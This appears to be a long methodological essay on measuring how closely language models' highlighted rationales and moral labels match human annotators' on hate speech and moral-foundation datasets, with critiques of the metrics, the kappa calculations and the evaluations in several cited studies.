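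BERTScore compares the meanings of two spans. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. BERTScore then pairs each word in one span with the most similar word in the other, does this in both directions, and combines the average similarities into one score. If the model had written "they were dishonest", its Jaccard overlap with "lied about it" would be 0, but its BERTScore would reflect the similar meaning.

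That makes BERTScore useful for paraphrases. It is less suited to a model that is supposed to copy words from the text, because the model can score well by picking different words with a similar meaning. Unrelated texts also tend to score well above zero unless the researcher rescales the results, so two texts with a BERTScore of 0.7 could be less similar than the number suggests.

A text can have more than one label, each with its own span. If the person also labels the sentence "harm" and highlights "took our wages", there are at least four ways to calculate the overlap.

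| Method | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | The model's span and the "cheating" span | 0.14 |
| Pooled | The model's span and the two human spans joined together | 0.57 |
| Bidirectional | Each span and its best match on the other side, averaged over both directions | 0.49 |
| Maximum pairwise | The model's span and whichever human span fits it best | 0.60 |

The maximum-pairwise score is 3/5 because the model's five words include all three words of "took our wages". But the person highlighted those words as evidence of harm, and the model highlighted them as evidence of cheating. A high score shows that the model highlighted words somebody considered morally important, possibly for a different reason.

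This leniency has some merit. Taking someone's wages is surely evidence of cheating as well as harm, and the person may have left those words out of the "cheating" span only because of the rule against reusing them. In that case 0.14 is too harsh, because an annotator who could reuse words might have highlighted almost exactly what the model did.

Whichever method researchers choose, they need a baseline. A model that highlighted all eight words would have an overlap of 3/8, or 0.38, with the "cheating" span. This is more than twice the score of the model that highlighted only some of the words.

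### Two models in four languages

Trager and colleagues tested two models on MFTCXplain: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a model they call GPT-4o mini in their description of the experiment but GPT-4o in their table of results. The second was almost certainly GPT-4o mini, since they link to that model and say they chose it for its balance of performance and cost. In comparisons with other tests, the scores listed under GPT-4o are best treated as results for the smaller model.

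For each tweet, the models had to decide whether it was hate speech, choose the most prominent moral category, and give a brief justification that highlighted the words behind the choice. Trager and colleagues used three kinds of prompt: a zero-shot prompt with only instructions, a four-shot prompt that added four solved examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to work through numbered steps. They tested two models with each prompt in four languages, for a total of 24 runs.

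The scoring rule for moral labels was generous. The model was told to give the most prominent category, but its answer counted as correct if it matched any of a tweet's human labels. If an annotator ranked "betrayal" first and "harm" third, a model that answered "harm" got full credit.

F1 for hate speech ranged from 0.609 to 0.836, and F1 for moral categories from 0.183 to 0.440. Trager and colleagues say in their abstract that the moral scores are below 0.35, but five of the 24 runs, all in Italian, scored higher. Their general point holds, since the best moral score is well below the worst hate speech score.

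The gap between the tasks is partly due to the number of answers the model can choose from. About half the tweets are hateful, so random guessing would get an F1 of about 0.5 on hate speech. With ten moral categories and "none", guessing would get only around 0.1. The averages over all runs are 0.71 and 0.30, so both are roughly 0.2 above guessing. The models still have much more room to improve on the moral categories, but subtracting one F1 score from the other exaggerates the difference in skill.

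Averaging the six runs in each language gives the following picture.

| Language | Hate speech F1 | Moral F1 | Jaccard | Maximum-pairwise Jaccard | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Persian | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Portuguese | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Trager and colleagues attribute low scores in Persian and Portuguese to the difficulty models have with underrepresented languages. But the models did no better in English, which is surely the best represented language in their training data. Italian is the exception, and it had some advantages. Its hate speech labels may coincide with the sources of the tweets, and its highlighting instructions were more precise. The first three columns of scores therefore give more reason to look for something unusual in the Italian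 test than for a problem with Persian.

The other two columns show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Portuguese has the highest maximum-pairwise overlap and the lowest BERTScore, while Persian has the lowest overlap and the highest BERTScore. BERTScore may use a different scale in each language, because the numbers that represent Persian words may lie closer together to begin with. This is more likely than the models conveying the meaning of Persian spans better while choosing the wrong words. Comparing BERTScores across languages is unwise without first checking what unrelated spans score in each.

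Overlap scores can depend heavily on how multiple spans are compared. In Portuguese, with chain-of-thought prompting, the GPT model's plain Jaccard overlap was 0.099, the lowest of all, which Trager and colleagues call a "severe misalignment". The maximum-pairwise overlap for the same answers was 0.442, so the model must often have chosen words that somebody had highlighted, though perhaps for another label. Portuguese was also the only language with two annotators, so if the comparison included both people's spans, the model had more chances of a good match than in the other languages.

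The bidirectional scores are harder to interpret. The printed formula defines bidirectional Jaccard as the average of the model-to-human and human-to-model overlaps. Those two numbers are always equal, so the average should equal the plain Jaccard overlap, but it is higher in all 24 runs. Trager and colleagues may have matched each span with its best counterpart, as in the table of methods above, but that can't explain the nine runs in which the bidirectional score is higher than the maximum-pairwise one. Until someone checks the code, the plain and maximum-pairwise scores are safer to use. Even so, in one Persian run the plain score is unexpectedly higher than the maximum-pairwise one, which could happen if the plain score pools the human spans.

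The two people who annotated the Portuguese tweets had an average overlap of only 0.63 with each other, so none of these overlaps should be judged against a perfect score of 1.

### What the prompt changes

The same 24 runs can be grouped by prompt instead of language.

| Prompt | Hate speech F1 | Moral F1 | Jaccard | Maximum-pairwise Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
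| Four-shot | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Chain of thought | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

On average, the prompt made almost no difference to the labels, but the solved examples lowered the overlap between the models' highlighted spans and people's by about a fifth. The largest drop was for Llama in English, whose plain Jaccard overlap fell from 0.347 to 0.147 with the examples, while its moral F1 fell only from 0.324 to 0.301. Since its labels stayed nearly the same, the four examples probably changed how the model presented its reasons more than the reasons themselves.

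In one of the four English examples, the explanation is a sentence of commentary about the word "vile". In another, it is nearly the whole tweet, and in the other two it is a phrase copied from the text. A model that imitates the first will write prose, and one that imitates the second will highlight almost everything, so neither will produce the short spans that the human annotators had to mark.

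Added commentary can lower the score of a correct answer. Suppose a model is given the sentence about wages and writes, "The phrase 'lied about it' accuses them of dishonesty." The model has identified exactly the span the person highlighted, but if the program compares all nine words with the three in the span, the Jaccard overlap is only 3/9, or 0.33. Trager and colleagues found that models sometimes returned only the rationale and sometimes added unrequested explanations, and that this varied by language. Their prompts encouraged some of this, since they contained both a request for "a brief evidence based justification" and an instruction to add no explanations.

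The Italian instructions were clearer because they required the model to copy the exact words or phrases that led to its choice, and all four Italian examples contain quoted text. This may have contributed to the higher plain overlap in Italian, but it would not explain why Italian also had the best scores for hate speech and moral categories. Giving the same model the same Italian tweets with the looser instructions would test whether the instructions affected the overlap.

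Trager and colleagues also report that the models' rationales were much longer than the human ones, which they say averaged 14.2 words in English, 15 in Italian, 16.9 in Persian and 13.7 in Portuguese. But according to their own corpus statistics, these are the average sentence lengths in the tweets. The human spans were presumably shorter, since they had to be as small as possible. The figures for the models also count every word of the response, including any commentary. The comparison therefore can't show that the models highlighted more words than people did.

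Answer length also does not seem to be the main reason for the low overlap. Four-shot prompts produced the shortest answers in every language, yet they had the lowest average overlap. If the models' main problem had been including too much, shorter answers should have matched the human spans better.

Vargas and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B on HateBRMoralXplain. In different versions of the task, they asked for a hate speech label, a moral category with an explanation, or all three. Some versions also included a definition of hate speech or some background on Brazilian politics. Asking for all three raised the moral F1 in all six Portuguese comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points, but the best moral F1 was still only 0.38.

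Asking a model for its moral reasons had a less consistent effect on its hate speech labels. F1 rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two, and the only large gain was 7 points, for GPT-4o mini with the political background. The highest hate speech score, 0.901, came from Llama with a definition and no moral question. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the best prompts combine the two tasks, which is true of GPT-4o mini but not of Llama.

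Removing the descriptions of the moral foundations and the more detailed guidance also lowered moral F1, by 34% for GPT-4o mini and 36% for Llama. The category names alone were evidently not enough, perhaps because "purity" or "authority" has a broader meaning in ordinary language than in the theory.

### Why two words matched so poorly

For the Instagram comments, Vargas and colleagues found that the models identified an average of 1.93 words, while people highlighted around five. At first, this seems to be the opposite of the problem with the tweets. Here are the two tests side by side, using the Portuguese results for the tweets.

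| | MFTCXplain tweets | HateBRMoralXplain comments |
|---|---|---|
| Length given for people | 13.7 words (average sentence length) | Around 5 words |
| Length given for models | Longer than the human figure | 1.93 words |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

This more likely comes from how the researchers processed the answers than from differences in the prompts or models. One team counted whole responses, and the other seems to have counted only the words that a model picked out. The answer about lying contains nine words by the first method and three by the second. The request for an explanation is worded the same in the English zero-shot prompt for the tweets and the prompt for the comments. Both tests probably included GPT-4o mini, and the two versions of Llama are closely related.

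BERTScore also differs between the comments and the tweets, probably for reasons other than the models' abilities. The comments have a lower Jaccard overlap than most of the Portuguese runs on the tweets, but at least twice the BERTScore. The two teams may have used different language models to calculate BERTScore, or only one of them may have rescaled the results. Vargas and colleagues call their BERTScores reasonable, but we can't tell without a score for mismatched pairs of spans to compare them with.

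Their suggestion that the models tended to find the correct words but missed other parts of the human rationale is doubtful, because the models must often have picked words that the person had not highlighted, or no words at all. If a model's 1.93 words always fell inside a five-word human span, the overlap would be about 0.39, not 0.11. The human spans may have been longer, since the dataset's averages for the separate categories work out at about 8 words overall, but the overlap would still be about 0.24.

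The models' overlap of 0.11 is low even compared with highlighting every word of every comment. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) reports an average length of 23.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) for 5,040 of these comments. Highlighting all of a comment that long would give an overlap of about a third with an eight-word human span, roughly three times the models' score. This is only a rough estimate because it ignores variation in length.

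Some of the mismatches probably occur because the model and the annotators chose different labels. With the prompt Vargas and colleagues used for this comparison, moral F1 was about 0.37, so the models frequently chose a category that no annotator had chosen, and would then be expected to highlight different words. For the comment "The people HATE you, bunch of criminals", a model that answers "harm" and highlights "HATE" has made a sensible choice, but its overlap with "bunch of criminals", the span for cheating, is 0.

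Language could be another cause, since the printed instructions are in English and the comments are in Portuguese. If a model gave its evidence in English, it would share almost no words with the human span, even if the model understood the comment well. We would then expect low Jaccard overlap and high BERTScore. Reading 50 of the answers would show whether this happened.

### Right words, wrong label

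Both teams average the overlap over all the texts they score, whether or not the model chose the right label. This makes it hard to learn anything from the spans beyond what the labels already show.

The published averages can't show whether a model's overlap with people's highlighted words is low mainly because its labels are often wrong. For example, a model might give 40 of 100 tweets the correct moral label and have an average overlap of 0.27. If the overlap is 0.50 for the 40 correct labels and 0.12 for the 60 incorrect ones, the model highlights reasonably similar words to people when it agrees with their label, and the low average mostly reflects its wrong labels. If the overlap is 0.27 for both groups, even its correct labels often rest on different words from the ones people chose, which label accuracy alone would not show.

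When a model labels a text incorrectly, it may be relying on the same words as a person but putting them in a different category. Trager and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compiled their lists of typical words again, using Llama's labels instead of the human ones. In English, "liberal" is typical of "harm" in the human labels but of "degradation" in Llama's. "God" is typical of "purity" in the human labels, but in Llama's it is typical of "care" in Portuguese and of both "purity" and "authority" in Italian.

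Most of the typical words differ between the two lists, though both connect a hashtag calling Bolsonaro a traitor with "betrayal". Each list has only five words per category, so the lists can't show how often the model and the annotator disagreed about the same tweet. Still, insulting liberals could reasonably count as degradation, and "God bless you" as care, so some of Llama's errors may depend on where one sets the boundary between categories.

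Researchers could find out by reporting how often the model gets both the label and the span right, only the label, only the span, or neither. A rationale adds the most information beyond label accuracy when the label is right and the span is wrong. To count these cases fairly, researchers would need to compare the model's span only with human spans for the same label. Maximum-pairwise overlap is unsuitable because it could credit a label of "cheating" for matching the evidence of harm, as in the sentence about wages. The datasets make this comparison possible because they tie each human span to a label.

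### Training a model on human spans

All these results come from models released in 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Fu and Rizoiu's 2026 study of MFTCXplain also used 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their results are useful mainly because they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the spans people had highlighted.

On tweets unseen in training, Fu and Rizoiu's model had an IOU F1 of 0.62 and a token F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.14 and 0.12 for a version without the span training. Fu and Rizoiu define IOU F1 as the average overlap, while Vargas and colleagues define it as the share of items with an overlap above 0.5. The scores of the version without span training don't fit the first definition, because average token F1 can't be lower than average overlap. All the scores would fit the second, so Fu and Rizoiu may have used that one in practice. If so,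 the trained model's highlights overlapped the human ones by more than half on 62% of the tweets.

The labels improved much less. Training on spans raised F1 from 0.42 to 0.47 for the ten moral categories and from 0.57 to 0.59 when each virtue was merged with its vice. A model can therefore become several times better at highlighting the words a person would highlight while its labels hardly improve. Its labels may also improve while its highlighting hardly does, in which case label accuracy is a poor guide to how closely its highlighted words match a person's.

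Their tests of other models are further evidence that the format of the task matters. In one, GPT-4o mini could choose several of the five merged foundations for each tweet, and it got an F1 of 0.52. It averaged 0.28 in the original experiment, where it had to choose one of ten categories. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because merging the categories makes the task easier and Fu and Rizoiu also tuned the cut-off for each label. But the score of 0.28 clearly understates how well the model can identify moral categories.

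On hate speech, by contrast, Fu and Rizoiu's scores for GPT-4o mini were lower than the original scores. Without examples, the model had an F1 of 0.43 on the hateful class, while the lowest zero-shot score for the GPT model in the original test was 0.624. Some of the difference may come from the data. Fu and Rizoiu tested on only part of the dataset, which they list as 3,245 tweets, 39% of them hateful, while the original paper describes 3,000 tweets, 48% hateful. Until researchers agree on a fixed test set and prompt, a difference between two papers' scores is not reliable evidence of a difference between two models.

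The high overlap after training may partly reflect the annotators' habits. English, Italian and Persian each had a single annotator, so the model learned from one person's highlights and was then tested on more highlights by the same person. It could do well by learning that this person usually marks whole clauses or leaves out names. The prompted models could not learn such habits. A second person's highlights for the same tweets would show how much of the improvement comes from recognising moral evidence and how much from imitating one annotator.

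## How far people agree on the reason

A model's overlap with one person's highlighted words is hard to judge without knowing how much two people's highlights overlap. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Disagreeing Rationales* for two of the older hate speech datasets. The average Jaccard overlap between annotators was 0.35 in HateXplain, where three people annotated each English post, and 0.67 in HateBRXplain, where two experts annotated each Brazilian comment. A model with an overlap of 0.30 would therefore be close to the human average on HateXplain but at less than half of it on HateBRXplain.

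Agreement on labels is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement on the reason. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works for any number of annotators. In HateXplain, alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words, so people agreed slightly more about which words justified the label than about the label itself. In HateBRXplain, they agreed more about the label, with an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for words.

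### Two readers of the same tweets

Only the Portuguese part of MFTCXplain has a second annotator. The two annotators were graduate students from different Brazilian states who had trained on the coding guide through lectures, discussion and practice. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.6 for every moral category, and above 0.8 for "loyalty", "subversion", "degradation" and "non-moral". Trager and colleagues compared highlighted words by matching the annotators' spans by rank, so the words highlighted for one annotator's main label were paired with those highlighted for the other's.

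| Rank of the label | Jaccard | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.590 | 0.690 | 0.886 |
| Second | 0.632 | 0.700 | 0.906 |
| Third | 0.551 | 0.626 | 0.909 |

Trager and colleagues also give an overall similarity of 0.631, but the three Jaccard scores average only 0.591. The overall figure probably combines Jaccard and F1 scores, since all six together average 0.631. For comparison with a model's Jaccard overlap, 0.59 is the better figure.

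Overlap varied a lot around these averages. If every pair of second-ranked spans had overlapped by exactly 0.632, their token F1 would have been 0.77. It was 0.70, which is only possible if some pairs matched almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Many of the disagreements therefore probably involved more than a word or two at the edge of a span.

Matching by rank may have produced some of the complete misses. Suppose both annotators label a tweet "betrayal" and "cheating" and highlight the same words for each label, but rank the two labels in opposite orders. Their overlap could be 0, even though they disagree only about which concern stands out more. Matching the spans by label would avoid this.

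The scores also reflect a discussion that Trager and colleagues held once the annotators had finished. It cleared up some misunderstandings about the task and raised agreement on both labels and spans, but Trager and colleagues don't give the earlier scores. Some of the changes were presumably corrections, but others may have been one annotator giving way to the other. Hoover and colleagues didn't push their annotators to agree for this reason.

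In English, Italian and Persian, the single annotator discussed difficult cases with the researchers. This can make one person's work more consistent, but it doesn't show what a second person would have highlighted. The models' average overlap of 0.35 in Italian could therefore be as good as a second annotator's if Italian annotators agree as little as those on HateXplain, or about half as good if they agree as much as the two experts on HateBRXplain.

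### Setting the models beside the annotators

We can compare the models with a second person only in Portuguese. The figures for people cover their first-ranked spans, and those for models cover all six runs.

| Measure | Two people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Jaccard | 0.590 | 0.099 to 0.339 |
| Maximum-pairwise Jaccard | Not reported | 0.262 to 0.565 |
| BERTScore | 0.886 | 0.198 to 0.361 |

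On plain Jaccard overlap, the best run reached 57% of the human score and the worst 17%. Comparing the best maximum-pairwise score, 0.565, with the human score of 0.590 would unfairly favor the model, because it was scored on its best match among all of a tweet's human spans, while each person's first span had only one span to match.

Trager and colleagues give no maximum-pairwise score for the two people. It would be at least 0.590, and probably well above that, because the best match for one person's first span must be at least as good as its match with the other person's first span.

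Plain Jaccard is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, but it still favours the people. They had discussed the task with each other and usually agreed on the label, which the models often got wrong. A fairer test would use the highlights people made before the discussion and include only the tweets on which the two sides chose the same label. The gap would probably shrink, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

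BERTScore is the least reliable of the three metrics, although it appears to show the widest gap. As in the comparison between the tweets and the Instagram comments, the two sets of scores may be on different scales, possibly because only the models' scores were rescaled.

Human agreement is also useful for checking scores that look too good. Vargas and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier that was right about hate speech only 54% of the time, on a dataset that is half hateful. Yet the token F1 for the words it highlighted was 0.90, well above the 0.69 that two trained people reached on the tweets. A version that never trained on the annotator's highlights still scored 0.88, so the high score can't come only from learning the annotator's habits, and the calculation probably gives credit for something easy.

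No published figure shows how far people overlap on the moral spans in HateBRMoralXplain. Two annotators worked on the dataset, but the classifiers are compared with the first annotator's highlights. The closest available figures for overlap between people are 0.67, for offensive words in the same comments, and 0.59, for moral words in the Portuguese tweets. Both are more than five times the language models' 0.11, so the models would very likely still score well below a second annotator, unless their low score comes from how the researchers processed the answers. Vargas and colleagues have released each annotator's work separately, so anyone could calculate the missing figure.

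### Kappa for categories without an order

Vargas and colleagues report agreement on the moral labels, with a kappa of 0.811 for the first-ranked label, 0.671 for the second and 0.612 for the third. However, they used quadratically weighted kappa, which is meant for ordered scales.

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense when annotators rate insults as mild, moderate or severe, since "mild" is further from "severe" than from "moderate". Quadratic weights make the penalty grow with the square of the distance, so a two-step disagreement carries four times the penalty of a one-step disagreement.

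Moral categories have no such order, as harm doesn't lie between fairness and purity. Vargas and colleagues justify the weights in the appendix by stating that the labels "follow an ordinal scale with three categories", but the annotators chose from ten moral categories and a non-moral one. The three categories may refer to the three ranks, which are ordered. But each rank had its own kappa, and within a rank the annotators' answers were still unordered categories.

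The software they used, scikit-learn, must order the categories before it can measure distances between them. By default it sorts text labels alphabetically, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose two people label 60 comments, each using "fairness", "harm" and "purity" 20 times, and agree on 40 of them.

| Where the 20 disagreements fall | Ordinary kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|
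| All between "fairness" and "harm" | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All between "fairness" and "purity" | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The annotators agree equally often in both cases, and agreement looks good in one and very poor in the other only because the set of labels differs. The published kappas could therefore be too high or too low. Vargas and colleagues also conclude that most disagreements were between "neighboring categories", but this cannot be interpreted without knowing which moral categories count as neighbours.

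Their printed formula is also wrong, because it puts weights that increase with agreement into an equation designed for weights that increase with disagreement. Perfect agreement would therefore give a kappa of zero or less. This is probably only a writing error, since scikit-learn uses the correct version.

The treatment of missing labels may matter more. Vargas and colleagues excluded comments from a rank's agreement score if either annotator had left that rank blank. If one annotator saw a second moral concern in a comment and the other saw none, their disagreement doesn't count. The kappas of 0.671 and 0.612 therefore measure only whether annotators who both saw a further concern gave it the same label. For about 9% of the hateful comments, the annotators shared no moral label at any rank.

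Researchers would do better to calculate an unweighted kappa for each category, as Trager and colleagues did for the Portuguese tweets. They could instead use Krippendorff's alpha with a distance that gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap, which also makes the ranking irrelevant. They could reasonably treat "harm" and "care" as closer than "harm" and "purity", as long as they choose the distances themselves and defend them.

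### When labels and reasons come apart

Low agreement can mean that annotators were careless, or that they had different but defensible readings of the text. Muscato and colleagues print the annotations for a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of illegal immigration and Muslim refugees:

| Annotator | Label | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
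| 2 | Offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 3 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

Annotators 1 and 2 chose different labels, but of the nine words they highlighted between them, they had five in common. They were evidently reacting to much the same thing but disagreed about where offensive speech becomes hateful. Only annotator 2 highlighted "idiot", which fits a reading of the post as mainly rude. None of this looks like a mistake. Without the highlights, we would know only that the vote was two to one.

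Two people can choose the same label and both have good evidence for it, yet have an overlap of 0 between the words they mark as the reason. For example, both could label "They took our wages and lied about it" as "cheating", with one marking the words about the wages and the other marking the words about the lie.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how often annotators give the same kind of reason in natural language inference, where they decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The study sorted the written explanations in two datasets into eight kinds of reason, then compared the kinds given by pairs of annotators.

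| Labels from four annotators | Same kind of reason, VariErr | Same kind of reason, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three the same | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Split three ways | 50% | 54% |

In LiveNLI, annotators who all chose the same label were only slightly more likely to share a reason than annotators who split three ways. In one example, they compared a text about an author who began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency with the statement that the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator answered "neutral" because the text gives no information about whether the hunches were realistic. Another gave almost the same reason for "contradiction". A third also chose "contradiction", but argued that someone planning to write about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic ideas.

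Hong and colleagues found that agreement on the reason predicts agreement on the label better than the reverse, partly because some reasons imply one label almost by definition. For example, if the reason is that the text doesn't mention something, the natural label is "neutral". Moral reasons such as "breaks a promise" also point towards one verdict, but people who disagree about a moral case often disagree about how much a reason matters, which is rarely an issue in language inference. The percentages may therefore be quite different for moral judgements.

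They also found that annotators consistently prefer certain kinds of explanation. One LiveNLI annotator relied on background knowledge and inference in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%. A reference written by a single annotator would reflect that person's style, and a model with a different style would repeatedly lose points for it.

### Telling an error from a difference

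The second annotator of the hunches arguably made a mistake, since a text can't contradict a statement just by not mentioning it. But researchers who decide for themselves which answers are mistakes may remove views they don't share. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) left that decision to the person who gave the answer.

Four annotators labeled 500 language inference items and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the explanation made sense for the label in all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without seeing who wrote them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

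In one example, the text says a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to be judged is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "contradiction", citing the price of 5 or 6 cents. In the second round the same annotator rejected this explanation, presumably having noticed that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a vote among them would count the answer as a legitimate difference, even though its author judged it an error.

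Of the 500 items, 188 (37.6%) had at least one such error. The rate is probably lower elsewhere, because these items came from a collection of texts on which people had already disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed answers that the annotators who gave them no longer accepted. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only the answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second increase is less impressive than it looks, because removing unpopular answers raises agreement whether or not those answers are wrong.

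Having colleagues vote on moral labels would be risky because the annotators of both span datasets leaned liberal overall. A liberal majority might reject a conservative's "degradation" label for a post about abortion, although the coding guide treats that reading as legitimate. Self-review is safer and would adapt easily to spans. Annotators would see each category with its highlighted words and decide whether the words support it. Two people who highlighted different evidence for "cheating" could then accept each other's spans, which would show that their overlap of 0 was not a real disagreement.

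Self-review has weaknesses too. Someone may drop a good answer after seeing that everyone else chose another. They may also sincerely change their mind about a moral question, which doesn't mean the first answer was a mistake. Judging evidence that others selected is also hard. When Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlights for 40 posts, agreement was low. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, plausibility ratings for the highlights ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5.

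When several people annotate the same items, a statistical model can also separate the difficulty of an item from stable differences between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does this for the VariErr data with a model of measurement error. In a set of tweets, for example, a person who highlights whole clauses every time has a stable habit, while a particular tweet in which everyone highlights something different is hard to interpret. Neither pattern is visible in data from a single annotator.

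### What a better reference would cost

The simplest improvement is a second annotator in every language. In VariErr, each person took about 26 hours to label and explain 500 items, or roughly three minutes per item. If moral highlighting takes about as long, a second person could annotate 200 tweets in about ten hours. That would be enough to estimate the average overlap to within about 0.05, assuming overlap varies as much as it does in Portuguese. Checking for errors would add time. VariErr's second round took another 15 hours per person, which brought the total for four people to 164 hours.

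Researchers then have to decide how to combine the annotators' highlights. For the HateXplain post about immigration, a majority vote keeps the same six words that annotator 1 chose and drops "idiot". Taking every word that anyone highlighted gives nine words, a set that no single annotator chose. A graded reference records the share of annotators who chose each word, so "immigration" gets 1, "illegal" gets 0.67 and "idiot" gets 0.33.

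Muscato and colleagues trained small classifiers on either the full spread of annotators' answers or the majority answer alone. Training on the full spread helped one type of classifier predict how annotators would divide between labels. On HateXplain, the average distance between its predicted split and the real one (0 is a perfect match) was 0.118, compared with 0.180 when it was trained on majority answers.

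They conclude that softer references also generally improve the highlighted words, but their results are mixed. On HateBRXplain, this classifier's IOU F1 was 0.716 with the majority reference and at most 0.429 with any other. On HateXplain, a version trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IOU F1, which gives little support for preserving people's disagreements. For the immigration post, the classifier trained on the full spread highlighted all nine words and gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although two of the three annotators had chosen "hate speech".

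Graded references also need more annotators than either moral span dataset has. With two annotators, a word can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and one person's mistake counts as much as a considered minority view, so it makes sense to check for errors first.

When evaluating a model, it is probably best to keep each person's annotations separate. A researcher can measure how much the highlights overlap between each pair of annotators who gave the same label, then do the same for the model and each annotator. If the model's scores fall within the human range, its highlights match people's about as well as people's match each other's. This requires publishing each person's annotations separately, which raises privacy concerns. Both teams asked annotators about their income, sexual orientation, politics and personality so that others could study bias. With only two annotators, publishing those answers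 beside each person's highlights would reveal a lot about each of them. It would also explain little, because the two people who annotated HateBRMoralXplain differ in politics, race and region, and the effects of these differences can't be separated.

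## The same verdict for different reasons

People who agree on a label often disagree on the reason for it, so a model that matches their labels may disagree with their reasons too. The argument that this matters has four steps:

1. A matching label shows only that the model and the person reached the same verdict on one text.
2. The same verdict can rest on different grounds, meaning the facts or principles that count in its favour.
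3. Judges with different grounds will reach different verdicts in some new cases.
4. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model shares people's moral judgement.

A label records only a verdict, and people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. It is less certain that those reasons will lead to different verdicts on new cases. One person may condemn theft because it hurts the owner and another because their religion forbids it, and they might never meet a theft they disagree about. Anyone who cares only about a model's decisions can ignore such a difference until somebody shows that it changes them, but a teacher who wants pupils to learn why cheating is wrong has a reason to care either way.

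### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes getting the verdict right from getting it right for good reasons. It defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce such outputs "based on morally relevant considerations".

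*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used competence to mean what a speaker knows about a language and performance to mean the use of that knowledge in speech. People who know a language well still make slips, so their performance can be worse than their competence. Haas and colleagues worry about the reverse, a model that gives good answers without the competence those answers suggest.

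One case is a sperm donation that would make a man both the father and the genetic half-brother of the same child. A model might call the donation inappropriate for reasons that apply to typical incest, such as the health risks when close relatives have a child. If the donor and the mother are unrelated, there is no such risk, so even someone who agrees with the verdict should reject that reason.

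Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, gave simpler examples to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie is part of a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the lie is part of a surprise party, but not when only the day changes. Testers can check this by swapping features in and out of a scenario, much as the paired scenarios in ETHICS do.

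Haas and colleagues also argue that assessing competence is critical for predicting what a model will do. This argument depends on the claim about new cases, because a model's reasons can help predict its behaviour only if they affect its later verdicts.

### Five hundred items with reasons

Machidon and colleagues test most directly whether models that match people's labels also give the same reasons. They chose 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS, leaving out those that a reader could settle from factual plausibility or a telltale word. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item, as did seven models. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, make up what they call the frontier group. The other four are smaller open models from the Gemma and GaMS families.

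The form of the reason depended on the part:

- **Commonsense morality:** one or more of ten principles, but only for acts that the annotator judged wrong.
- **Deontology:** one status for the case (impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong), plus principles from the same list if the annotator saw a moral issue.
- **Justice:** deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, or a short explanation of another kind.
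- **Utilitarianism and virtue ethics:** free text, which Machidon and colleagues set aside for later analysis.

The comparison of reasons therefore covers 300 items, and the label scores cover all five parts. The frontier models matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, and the best open model, Gemma 27B, matched it on 85.9%. Two people agreed with each other on 88.1%, but the models' task was slightly easier because the majority label of three people varies less than one person's label.

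The kappas make the models look better than they should. The frontier models' kappas against the majority are 0.849 to 0.857, compared with 0.755 among people, even though the raw agreement is nearly the same. Together, the kappas and raw agreement imply that 51% of labels would match by chance for people, which is about right with two options per item, but only 22% for the models. Machidon and colleagues probably pooled the models' labels from all five parts, which treats "option A is better" as a possible answer to a question about an excuse. Using 51% for the models as well would lower their kappas to 0.76 or 0.77, close to the human figure.

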